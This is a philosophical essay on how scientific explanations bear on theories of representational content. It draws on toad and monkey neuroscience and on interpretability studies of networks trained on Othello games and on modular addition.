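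n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y.

If n₁ is 4, X could be 6 and Y could be 2, or X could be 8 and Y could be 0. But the two neurons together give the exact value of both features:

X = n₁ + n₂

Y = n₁ − n₂.

If n₁ is 4 and n₂ is 2, then X is 6 and Y is 4 − 2 = 2. The same pair of firing rates therefore carries complete information about both X and Y.

They find the same arrangement in a 2013 study by Mante and colleagues. On each trial, a monkey (one of two macaques) watched a patch of moving red and green dots for three-quarters of a second. The balance of colours and the direction and strength of the motion varied between trials. A cue showed the monkey whether to judge colour or motion, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

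Most of these neurons responded to a mixture of things, such as colour, motion, the cue and the monkey's choice. But the activity of the whole population varied with colour in one direction and with motion in another, roughly at right angles to the first. This held in both tasks, even for the feature the monkey was supposed to ignore, which still slightly affected its answers.

Hacohen and Vishne argue that representation is exclusive, so to represent X is to represent only X. They compare it to legal marriage, where a person can be married to two people only if each marriage holds in a different country. Similarly, the population can represent both colour and motion only relative to different things, such as two functions that it serves. Both functions may exist in nature, but nothing in nature singles one out. Researchers do that when they focus on one and ignore the other, so their focus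 is part of what gives the population each content.

The comparison with marriage works against this conclusion. Each marriage is valid in its own country whether or not anyone is thinking about that country. Likewise, if the population represents colour relative to one function and motion relative to another, both facts could hold whether or not anyone is thinking about those functions.

Shea discusses the same study and reaches a different conclusion. He treats the network's activity as varying along two dimensions, one representing the dots' main colour and the other their main direction of motion. A separate state, which depends on the cue, represents which of the two will bring a reward and determines which dimension drives the choice. He concludes that the network represents both colour and motion in each task, rather than only colour in the colour task and only motion in the motion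 task, because the variation that has little effect in one task guides the monkey's choice in the other.

Something similar is possible with two neurons. If one later neuron adds n₁ and n₂ and another subtracts n₂ from n₁, the sum and the difference can be separate vehicles with one content each. If noise raises n₁ and n₂ by 1 each, the sum is too high by 2 but the difference is still correct. The brain would then misrepresent X and correctly represent Y, regardless of what any researcher does.

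This answer requires that the brain use the two directions separately, not just that researchers can decode both. The monkeys can base their choices on either feature, which is evidence that their brains can separate the two, but it doesn't show that they do so by using those particular directions.

Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The colour dimension could represent that most of the dots are red, that the middle of the screen is mostly red, or that a moving surface there is mostly red. These contents explain the monkeys' success equally well, and he thinks there is no fact about which is correct. A researcher who picks one of them for convenience is doing what Egan describes, but has only a few similar contents to choose from.

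### Real vehicles with optional contents

Egan treats vehicles as real and their contents as a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, suspect that she will have to be a realist about both or a pragmatist about both, because content is so important in identifying vehicles. Neuroscientists look for neural activity that correlates with something they take to be its content, such as a feature of a stimulus, and then revise their ideas about the vehicle and the content together. They may begin with one cell's firing rate and end up with the timing of its firing, or with the activity of a whole population.

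In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan responds that researchers correlate neural activity with experimental variables, not contents. These variables belong in the theory, and the dispute is over whether they fully determine content. She also argues that a provisional content can help researchers find a vehicle without being an essential property of it. This seems right, since a mechanic might find a fault by imagining that the engine was complaining, but the complaint would play no part in explaining the fault. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might not need content, but they think it wrong to ignore how scientists arrive at that theory.

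A version of their problem remains even in a finished theory. The activity of two neurons can be combined in endless ways, such as n₁ + n₂ or n₁ + 2n₂, and some fact must distinguish the combinations that are vehicles from those that are only mathematical constructions. Egan can appeal to what each combination correlates with and how later neurons respond to it. But those are among the main facts Shea uses to determine content. If they can determine which combinations are vehicles, they should also largely determine what those vehicles represent.

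The regress that arises when content depends on an interpreter is also a problem for Egan's view, because researchers' interests are themselves mental states about something. Hacohen and Vishne avoid the problem by limiting their claim to the representations that neuroscientists talk about, and they leave open whether thoughts have content of their own. Egan's book also covers thoughts. She denies that any special relation connects a thought to what it is about, which may be meant to remove the need for a source of content. But if interests explain why researchers assign one content rather than another, we can still ask what makes those interests about one thing rather than another.

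### What survives if interests matter

Even if content depends partly on researchers' interests, successful explanations would still support much of what Shea wants to establish. In the monkey's case, they would give just as much reason to believe that its brain has two quantities, that each rises with the number of objects in a bucket, and that the monkey compares them. All of this is part of Egan's theory proper. Predictions about how errors spread from one stage to the next would also stay the same, because they depend on the vehicles and the steps that connect them.

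Evidence could also still favour one content over another for a given purpose. If the monkey's neurons vary with number when number and surface area are varied independently, *number* is the better choice for explaining how the monkey gets the bucket with more objects, even if someone prefers to talk about area.

We would have to give up the assumption that there is always a correct answer about what internal states represent when people agree on all the causal facts. In the dispute about whether infants represent other people's beliefs, researchers could still find out whether an infant's internal states track what someone believes or only how that person behaves, and what the infant uses those states for. If both sides agreed on all of that, any remaining disagreement would be about which description was more useful.

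## Testing theories of content against scientific explanations

Shea argues from the success of an explanation to the content of an internal state. Philosophers can also use this argument to test theories of content. If an explanation gives a defeasible reason to believe that a rat's place cells represent locations, a theory of content should imply that they do, unless something defeats that reason. If a theory implied that the cells represent patterns of light on the rat's retina, the explanation's success would count against the theory. This test, which we can call the ascription test, compares the contents that a theory implies with those that scientific explanations assign.

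A mismatch doesn't refute a theory, but it is a reason to doubt the theory unless its defenders can answer it without appealing only to the theory itself. They might show, for instance, that the explanation would work just as well with the content their theory implies.

How much a match or mismatch should count depends on how good scientists are at assigning content. Suppose that theory T implies that a state represents X, a rival T′ implies that it represents Y, and researchers say that it represents X. Suppose also that X and Y are the only serious candidates, and that researchers pick the right one with probability r. Then

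P(researchers say X | T) / P(researchers say X | T′) = r / (1 − r).

If r is 0.8, the ratio is 4, so the researchers' verdict multiplies the odds in favour of T by four. Three such independent verdicts would multiply them by 64. If r is 0.5, the verdicts leave the odds unchanged. The same is true if researchers say X only because they already accept T, since they would then say X whichever theory was true.

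### What a toad's neurons represent

Philosophers have applied this test in most detail to the toad. Egan (2022) summarises the research in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*. Toads turn towards things that move lengthwise, as worms do. Three kinds of cell in the retina respond to moving things, but their responses don't match the toad's behaviour. The responses of T5-2 cells do. These neurons are further along the visual pathway, in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that contains several maps of the visual field. They fire when something worm-like moves through their own part of the visual field, and their firing directly makes the toad turn towards it. A moving strip of cardboard is enough to make them fire.

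Karen Neander used this research to defend her theory in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). According to a review by Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, the theory's basic rule is that a sensory state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of responding to C by producing that state. Natural selection shaped the toad's visual system to respond to certain shapes and movements. Whether a thing is edible makes no difference to the T5-2 cells unless it also affects how the thing looks or moves, so the rule excludes *food*. Both the moving object and the pattern of light it casts on the retina still satisfy the rule. Neander adds that when several conditions qualify, the state represents the one furthest back in the causal chain, so on her theory the firing represents a moving worm-like thing at a certain place.

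Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the consumer, the part of a system that reacts to a state. In the toad, the consumer is whatever makes the animal turn and snap. The state represents the condition that explains why those reactions helped the toad's ancestors. Turning towards a place and snapping helped when there was food there, so the state represents food at that place. Gravity and the absence of predators helped too, but Millikan uses the least detailed explanation that covers the behaviour, which doesn't include them.

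Shea's theory gives nearly the same answer, as it did for the frog. The correlation between the firing and food at a certain place directly explains how the toad gets fed.

| Theory | What determines the content | What the firing represents | Firing at a cardboard strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | What the cells have the function of responding to | A moving worm-like thing at a certain place | Correct |
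| Millikan | What made the resulting behaviour succeed | Food at that place | Error |
| Shea | Which correlation directly explains success | Food at that place | Error |

Egan thinks that Neander clearly wins this dispute, because *food* only loosely fits what the cells respond to. Shea replies that the scientists were trying to find out how toads track prey, and that this question makes sense only if what a toad tracks can differ from the features it uses to track it. He also argues that Neander's content explains failure poorly. A toad that moved somewhere full of small, dark, inedible moving things would do badly, but on Neander's theory its T5-2 cells would represent those things correctly every time.

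This second argument is weaker than it looks. Neander could say that the toad correctly detects worm-like things and goes hungry because they aren't food in its new home. That explains the failure without treating it as a misrepresentation, and the two of them disagree about whether the explanation should treat it as one.

Tying content to success also means that a state can represent something that never causes it. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which love the red of the setting sun and climb hills at dusk to see it. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. Pietroski thought it obvious that the kimus represent redness, since no living kimu has ever met a snorf. Shea accepts that if kimus were as simple as the systems he studies, their internal state would represent the direction free of snorfs. The ascription test doesn't apply to this case,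 because there is no science of kimus.

### Brains with many stages

Millikan's and Shea's theories agree about the toad but differ when information passes through many stages. Suppose that the visual system described earlier, which computes how surfaces are moving from the colour and motion of small patches, guides a hand to catch an object. In the explanation, the states for patches have one kind of content and the states for surfaces have another. Applying a consumer-based theory here requires identifying what consumes a state that responds to the colour of one patch.

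If the consumer is the system that moves the hand, the state has no behaviour of its own, because where the hand goes depends on all the patches together. No single condition therefore makes "the behaviour this state prompts" succeed. If the consumer is the next visual stage, its output is another representation. The obvious test of that stage's success is whether its output is correct, but this already assumes that the output has content. Shea doubts that we can define success here without this circularity. Brains also don't divide neatly into stages, because signals travel backwards and sideways and sometimes skip a stage.

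A defender of Millikan could say that selection shaped each stage to contribute something to catching things, but would then need to say what each stage contributes. Shea's theory uses the algorithm to explain this. Shea doesn't think the problem is decisive.

Learning causes further trouble. Millikan allows a learned state to inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it. If babies have a mechanism that evolved to recognise individuals by their faces, the state that baby Zeb forms on seeing his father Abe has the function of tracking Abe. But much learning comes from general-purpose mechanisms. Someone may learn the song of a loon, a water bird, through a mechanism whose function is just to find patterns in sound. That function doesn't determine whether the new state represents loons, one particular loon or a pattern of notes. Millikan also thinks learning by reward can create functions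 directly, which covers some cases, but the loon's song brings no reward.

The ascription test is more useful here than with the toad, because it doesn't matter exactly how scientists describe the patches and surfaces. Their explanation works only if the two stages have different contents, so a theory that can't assign them different contents has a problem.

### The moth and the charge of circularity

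*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that scientific explanations can't test theories of content in this way. It sets three conditions for a proper test:

- **Robustness:** scientists would assign the same content to the same state if the same circumstances arose again.
- **Reliability:** their ascriptions are a reliable source of evidence about content.
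- **Independence:** their ascriptions don't depend on the theory under test, so a change in the theory wouldn't change them.

According to the abstract, what scientists write fails the first condition. Its example is the A2 cell, an auditory neuron in moths. A 2009 study describes the cell in terms of a bat's echolocation calls, a 2013 study in terms of ultrasound, and a 2020 study in terms of the risk of bat predation.

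These descriptions needn't reflect any disagreement about the moth. The 2020 study's three authors also worked on the 2013 one, so it is more likely that they chose different words for different purposes. Even so, we can't use the descriptions to choose between the theories. Neander's theory would favour a type of sound as the content, while Millikan's and Shea's would favour something about bats or danger, and the scientists' wording varies on exactly this point. The descriptions do count against a theory on which the cell represents, say, air temperature.

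The abstract also cites Favela and Machery's survey as evidence that the concept of representation is imprecise. Researchers in the survey were unsure about saying that a brain area "represents" a face, which is a good reason not to read much into a scientist's choice of verb. But the survey varied the verb, so it can't show whether researchers who agree that a state represents something would also agree on what it represents.

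Philosophers can avoid relying on scientists' words by working out for themselves which contents an explanation needs. The abstract argues that Neander's attempt to do this fails the independence condition. She observes that neuroscientists explain the toad's behaviour by saying that its T5-2 cells are sensitive to worm-like things, and concludes that the cells represent worm-like things. This follows only if a state must be causally sensitive to what it represents, and that assumption comes from Neander's theory rather than from the science.

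Mendelovici and Bourget are more sympathetic. They say Neander argues from two principles that don't depend on her theory. One is that perceptual states must normally be causally sensitive to what they represent, and the other is that later processing must extract visual content from the retina.

The abstract's position is stronger here. The principle about causal sensitivity is very close to the theory's basic rule, so someone who rejects the rule will probably reject the principle too. The principle about extraction is more independent, since anyone who studies vision has to explain how the brain gets information out of the retina. But it excludes *food* only if extracting a content requires being able to tell food from cardboard. If extraction only requires that food is more likely to be present when the firing occurs, the toad's brain extracts *food* too.

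### Three ways to answer the objection

According to the abstract, the charge doesn't apply to Shea, since he doesn't explicitly appeal to such a test. He thinks a theory of content should show why recognising a system's contents lets us explain its behaviour better than we otherwise could. He thinks it is too strong to require that the explanation be impossible without content. He also doesn't require the theory to agree with scientists in every case, since he thinks they can assign the wrong contents.

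This handles the moth case, because a theory can meet Shea's demand whatever words scientists use. It handles the problem of circularity less well. By "behaviour" Shea mainly means an animal's success and failure in its environment, whereas Neander wrote that vision research is mainly about explaining visual processing. Each theory explains well what its author thinks content should explain, so Shea needs an independent reason to prefer his choice of what to explain.

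If the firing of the toad's cells represents whatever the cells respond to, then calling it a representation seems to add little to a list of the things that trigger it. Egan makes this point about Neander's account of the toad. Shea's contents, which explain success, at least connect the cells to why turning towards these things helps the toad, which the list leaves out. Egan would say that we can state this connection without mentioning content too, so the argument favours Shea over Neander but not over Egan's deflationism.

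Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, accuses Shea of a different kind of circularity. She points out that he compares content-based explanations only with step-by-step causal descriptions. He hardly discusses other approaches, such as dynamical systems theory, which models behaviour through changes in the state of a whole system, often without positing representations. She concludes that Shea assumes representations are real instead of showing that they are. Daniel Calder and Jonny Lee make a milder complaint in their review of Shea's book. They think he needs to say more about when we may infer that something is real from its value in explanations.

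In a reply to other critics, Shea says that representations are discovered rather than posited. Learning and selection favour systems that reliably achieve certain outcomes, and one way to do this is to calculate with internal states that correlate with things in the world. He thinks this pattern exists whether or not we need it to explain anything. Similarly, we can explain why dark moths outnumber pale ones in a forest of dark trees by saying only that birds eat the moths they can see, but natural selection is still happening. Shea seems right about the pattern, but this doesn't fully answer Salay, because someone who explains behaviour without representations could accept that the pattern exists and deny that it amounts to representation. Her objection is about whether there is any content, though, so it doesn't help us choose between Neander's theory and Shea's.

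Researchers can also answer the charge of circularity by testing ascriptions with further predictions. This works when the candidate contents imply different results, as *number* and *area* do for the monkey choosing between buckets. Researchers can see which of the two the monkey's neurons track without assuming that any theory of content is true. Such tests meet the independence condition, and trained neural networks allow many more of them because researchers can record and alter the networks' internal states in detail.

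In the toad's case, however, Neander and Shea both expect the T5-2 cells to fire at moving cardboard and to stay quiet when a worm keeps still. They disagree only about whether firing at cardboard is an error. Even learning might not settle this. Suppose that after a few useless snaps, a toad's cells stopped responding to cardboard. Shea could say that the toad had corrected a mistake about food, and Neander could say that its cells had come to represent a narrower range of shapes.

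Philosophers could also adjust theories and ascriptions together. They could find a theory that fits the ascriptions that seem most secure, then use it to correct the doubtful ones. Shea does something like this when he says that theorising about scientists' explanations may mean reclassifying some cases. This is reasonable in principle, since people use measurements to correct a map but also reject measurements that don't fit an otherwise good map. The risk is that two theories could each be made to fit by correcting different cases, for example if Neander discarded ascriptions of *food* to the toad and Shea discarded ascriptions of *worm-like thing*.

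One way to limit this is to ask whether a correction has any support apart from the theory that requires it. For example, Shea imagines a frog that lays its eggs in small pools, nearly always inside pitcher plants, which it finds by sight and smell. On some theories, a state represents whatever underlies the regular pattern in what the animal senses, which here is the plant. But a frog that laid its eggs in a suitable pool outside a pitcher plant would do just as well, and biologists could check this by seeing whether the eggs survived. This supports *water* as the content if content is meant to explain success, but not if it is meant to explain how the frog recognises the place.

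So appealing to further predictions avoids circularity completely but doesn't address some disputes. The other two replies address those disputes only by relying on a view about what content is supposed to explain.

### Does content always explain success?

The philosopher Robert Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, argues that Shea is wrong about this. On Rupert's account, cognitive scientists try to explain why people's behavior differs from what chance alone would produce. For example, people who have read a page of text write answers that match it far more closely than they would by chance. A parent may see a child's answers as a success or a failure, but a psychologist can model how the child produced them without doing so, just as meteorologists explain hurricanes without explaining them as disasters.

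Rupert gives many examples of behaviour that doesn't seem to be either a success or a failure. People throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration. They refuse to eat fudge shaped like faeces, though they know it is fudge. If the word "stamp" flashes up too briefly for them to notice it, they become more likely to write "lamp" when listing pieces of furniture. Psychologists also want to know why one person has delusions of grandeur and another believes he is dead.

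Shea replies that behaviour can succeed, in his sense, whether it is good or bad. Someone who stabs another person in the heart has succeeded if that is what the behaviour was for. He says delusions fit his view, because patients' lives go wrong partly through misrepresenting the world. He attributes priming, as in the "stamp" example, to the vehicles and not to their contents. He also thinks Rupert has answered the question of which behaviour cognitive scientists study, when the issue is which behaviour counts as successful.

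The reply about priming is convincing, at least for "stamp" and "lamp", which are alike in spelling and sound but not in meaning. The reply about delusions is less convincing. Misrepresentation may explain why both patients' lives go badly, but to explain why they behave so differently, we need to know what each of them believes. Shea could say that the states got their contents from other occasions, when they helped the person to succeed. Rupert anticipates this and points out that Shea counts two states as the same representation only if the system processes them in the same way, which may not hold in someone with a delusion.

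Shea can also say that delusions are beliefs, which his theory doesn't cover. This reply protects the theory, but then we can't assume that what holds for a toad's neurons holds for content in general. Rupert thinks the restriction is artificial, since a single psychological model can include both conscious beliefs and low-level visual states.

Rupert proposes treating the possible sources of content as variables in a statistical model. One variable might be how strongly a certain state in someone's brain has correlated with Pat's presence in the past. Researchers could then estimate how much of the variation in whether the person greets Pat is explained by this correlation, and compare that with the effect of evolution or of learning by reward. The comparison would show which sources matter. But as Shea says, scientists of all kinds study how some variables depend on others, so Rupert would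 still have to say what makes some of these dependencies cases of representation.

### A duplicate without a history

Neander, Millikan and Shea all make content depend on the past, through selection, learning or survival. Swampman, the accidental copy of Donald Davidson, has no such history. Millikan replies that he doesn't belong to the same scientific kind as people, so what we know about their representations doesn't carry over to him. Shea finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why content should depend on belonging to a historical kind. Like anyone else, Swampman would fall if he stepped off a cliff, and we could predict his behaviour in the same way too.

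In *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, Richmond (2025) uses the Swampman case in a way that avoids Millikan's reply. Suppose we send Swampman to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, without telling either team which man they have. Both teams record brain activity, build models of memory and navigation, and describe some internal states as representations. Richmond argues that the two sets of models would predict and explain equally well, in which case their success doesn't depend on the subject's history.

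The reasoning is similar to that behind the experiments that silenced parts of monkeys' brains. If removing something makes no difference, it wasn't needed, provided that nothing else took its place. Richmond sees nothing that could take the place of the missing history, since both teams use the same methods. He doesn't assume that Swampman has representations, just as the experimenters don't assume that the monkeys' brains are still working normally.

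Shea answers that a simple system without a history, such as the vehicle that an earthquake threw together, at first has no successes or failures for content to explain. He imagines two more systems that appear by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that the objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If only present tendencies determine what counts as success, Misser's misses are successes.

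Richmond responds that scientists can study how an animal forages, or how it gets from one place to another more often than by chance, without calling any of this success in Shea's sense. This is close to Rupert's view and seems right about prediction, but it is less clear that it covers error.

Egan suggests a source of error that doesn't involve history. If a device computes addition, it makes a mistake when it gets the inputs 57 and 43 and gives 99, whatever its origins. But something has to make it true that the device computes addition and has made a mistake, rather than correctly computing a slightly different function that gives 99 for those inputs. The device's usual behaviour might settle this if the mistake is rare, but if damage makes the mistake permanent, the device's present behaviour fits the other function better. Comparing the device with how it worked before the damage would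 help, but that relies on its history, though not on selection or learning.

Explanations that mention error therefore seem to need some standard beyond what a system does now, but they don't show that this standard must come from the kinds of history in Shea's theory. Studying real animals can't easily settle this, because they all have a history of selection, most learn, and their internal states correlate with the things those histories made important. A theory that requires history and one that requires only present correlations and tendencies could assign the same contents to every animal scientists have studied, in which case the ascription test would give no reason to prefer either theory.

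## Finding contents in trained neural networks

Neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of an animal's neurons, and when they silence some, others may take over. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have much better access. These networks are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from earlier layers and passes on the result. Training adjusts the connections between units until the network does its task well. The numbers the units produce for a given input are called activations. Researchers can read all of them, change any of them, and rerun the same input to see what difference the change makes.

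### Four conditions and two techniques

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent some feature:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system is able to use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature.
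- **Role:** the state is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman leaves open whether all four are necessary, and also what fixes a state's exact content.

Yetman measures the information that a state R carries about a feature z by how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about z:

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If a disc is equally likely to be black or white, H(z) is 1. If R indicates the right colour 90% of the time, whichever colour it is, H(z | R) is about 0.47, so R carries about 0.53 bits.

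Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature from the network's activations. To test whether the first layer of a translation program carries information about a text's language, they would collect that layer's activations for many English and French texts, train the probe on some, and test it on the rest. Yetman takes a simple probe's success as evidence of exploitability too, because the later layers of a large network can compute anything that a small linear probe can. The probe's success shows that the later layers could use the information, but not that they do.

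To test the other two conditions, researchers edit the activations and check whether the behaviour changes in a way that fits the content. In the simplest kind of edit, they add a vector v to the activations x,

x′ = x + αv,

where v is the direction in which the activations shift when the feature changes, and α sets the size of the edit.

Unlike Shea, Yetman doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always lined up a map of Toronto backwards would reliably get lost, but the map would still represent Toronto. Shea could reply that the map got its content from the use its makers intended. The disagreement matters little for the networks discussed here, because training shaped each one to succeed at a particular task.

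### A network that predicts Othello moves

The best-known example is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

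Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, in order, written as labels such as "A4", and its task was to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

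The model might have memorised games. To check, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, then tested that copy on games that included that opening. The new copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They used linear probes and slightly more complex nonlinear ones, and tried both on an untrained network for comparison. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

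| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison matters because a powerful probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves. Some of those traces remain even in an untrained network, so a probe that did this should have done fairly well there too. On the untrained network, however, the more powerful probe did hardly better than the linear one.

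To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square. Later layers also use information that this edit doesn't change, so the researchers repeated the edit in five successive layers. If the activations represent the board, the network should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board, including some that are illegal in the actual game.

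The researchers counted a mistake whenever the network's top predictions included an illegal move or left out a legal one. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes before the edit and 0.12 after it, over 1,000 cases. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

This fits Shea's argument well. The ascribed contents, together with the rules of Othello, predicted a specific list of moves for each edit, and the predictions were nearly always right. The boards that no legal game can reach are especially good evidence, because a network that had only memorised move sequences would have nothing stored for them.

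### From black and white to mine and yours

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the attributed contents needed revising. They trained a linear probe on the same network, but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for a linear probe trained to label discs black or white.

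Whose turn it is explains the difference. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is yours and white is about to move. A linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way, but a nonlinear probe can, which is why Li and colleagues needed one.

The new description also made editing easier. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 mistakes, about as few as the earlier method left. Adding the "empty" vector, which should erase a disc, left an average of 0.02.

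The success of the first edits didn't favour *black* over *mine*. On black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from yours to mine, so both contents predict the same new moves. But when the turn passes, a black disc that nobody captures stays black while switching from mine to yours, and the activations change with that switch. A vector for *mine* should make a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, whereas a vector for *black* should make it black on both. Nanda and colleagues used the same vectors throughout, and their edits worked. They also found parts of the network that draw information only from the current player's moves, and others that draw only from the opponent's.

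Shea's theory also favours *mine* and *yours* over *black* and *white*. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whatever their colours. An explanation in terms of black and white would also need to specify whose turn it is. So the first ascription predicted thousands of moves correctly but still got the content slightly wrong. The revision kept the claim that the network tracks each square and uses the result to predict legal moves.

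### How good is the network's board?

The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the whole board was correct with the first layer where all the legal moves were correct. Early in the game, the board was usually correct at an earlier layer. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct before the board was, and increasingly often as the game went on. Late in the game, most squares are full and most empty ones are legal moves, so the network may have a simpler method that doesn't need the whole board. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, leaving an average of 0.11 mistakes, so the network seems to use both methods.

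Later studies largely kept the view that the network works out the board and then the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) lists seven studies that support this view, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that networks trained on Othello games learn the structure of the game instead of memorising patterns. The method has also worked for chess. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), Mei and colleagues found that linear probes could read which piece was on which square, and that editing this information changed move probabilities in predictable ways.

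An untrained network is a fairly weak standard of comparison, however. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how well one could guess the board from simple facts about the moves. A classifier that knows who placed each disc and when, but never works out which discs have changed colour, gets about 80% of squares right. Garg calls this the floor. The score that someone with complete information could achieve, here 100%, is the ceiling. A probe's result can then be expressed as

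(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The linear probe for black and white got 74.5%, which is below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white covered 45% of the distance from floor to ceiling, though it was trained far less than the original. The linear probe for mine and yours got 98.6% and covered 92% of the distance. This is much better evidence that the network computes the effects of captures, and supports the revised content.

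The most serious challenge comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tested what networks carry over to new tasks. Suppose we randomly assign a 0 or a 1 to every possible board, then train the network a little further on a few games, each labelled with its board's number. Different orders of play can lead to the same board. If the network sorts games by their boards, it should give the same answer for games that reach the same board, and often give different answers for games that reach different boards.

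The Othello networks they tested showed only a weak tendency to do this. The networks had a stronger tendency to group games by their legal next moves, so two different boards tended to get the same answer if they allowed the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a network trained to predict planets' orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity or any other sensible law.

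This is compatible with the editing experiments, which show that the network uses information about the board to predict moves, whereas the new test shows what it relies on when it learns something else. During training, if two boards had the same legal moves, the network should predict the same next moves for both, however else the boards differed. Shea's argument depends only on the editing result, since it concerns the contents that explain how the network does the task it learned. But the new test's result is a reason not to say that the network "understands the board" and then expect it to do well at any task that involves one.

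### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can revise the content they assign to a state, as with Othello, and they can also disagree about the steps a network takes even when it always gets the right answer, as with modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add in this way with p = 59 numbers instead of 12.

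The networks they focused on arranged the numbers in circles, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a robust finding across studies of this task. Each circle places the number a at

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. This is a structural correspondence, because adding 1 to a number corresponds to turning through a fixed angle.

One way to add is to add the angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It relies on two identities:

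cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

This method requires the network to multiply, which some designs can't easily do. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. Since

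½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2),

the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at an angle of w(a + b)/2. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°. For 8 and 5, which also add up to 1, it is at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre but on the same line. Doubling either angle gives 30°, which is the right answer. All pairs with the same sum fall on one line, and the lines divide the circle into slices like those of a pizza.

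The score for each answer is now

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor makes the network less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If they are directly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so it can't be used to work out the sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another.

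Zhong and colleagues compared two networks. One had ordinary attention, which combines information from different inputs and lets the network multiply. The other had a fixed version that only averages. In the averaging network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two input numbers, as the pizza algorithm predicts. This dependence was much weaker in the network with ordinary attention.

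The researchers then edited both networks so that each could use only one circle. The averaging network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the numbers, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. For each circle in the averaging network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula for only 75%. So although both networks had learned the same sums, the averaging network seemed to have an internal state that varied with both the sum and the difference, while the other network's state seemed to represent the sum itself.

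The conclusion about the averaging network has held up better than the one about the clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons that used the same spacing in the networks Zhong and colleagues had released. If the supposed clock network had added the angles before this stage, the activity for all pairs of numbers should have formed a circle. Instead it filled a disc, as midpoints do, and looked almost the same as in the pizza network. After training hundreds more networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the two designs learn nearly the same thing and that the clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in practice.

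The disc is strong evidence against the clock account of these neurons, but it doesn't by itself explain why the output scores of Zhong's two networks differed so much. The networks may therefore still differ at a later stage.

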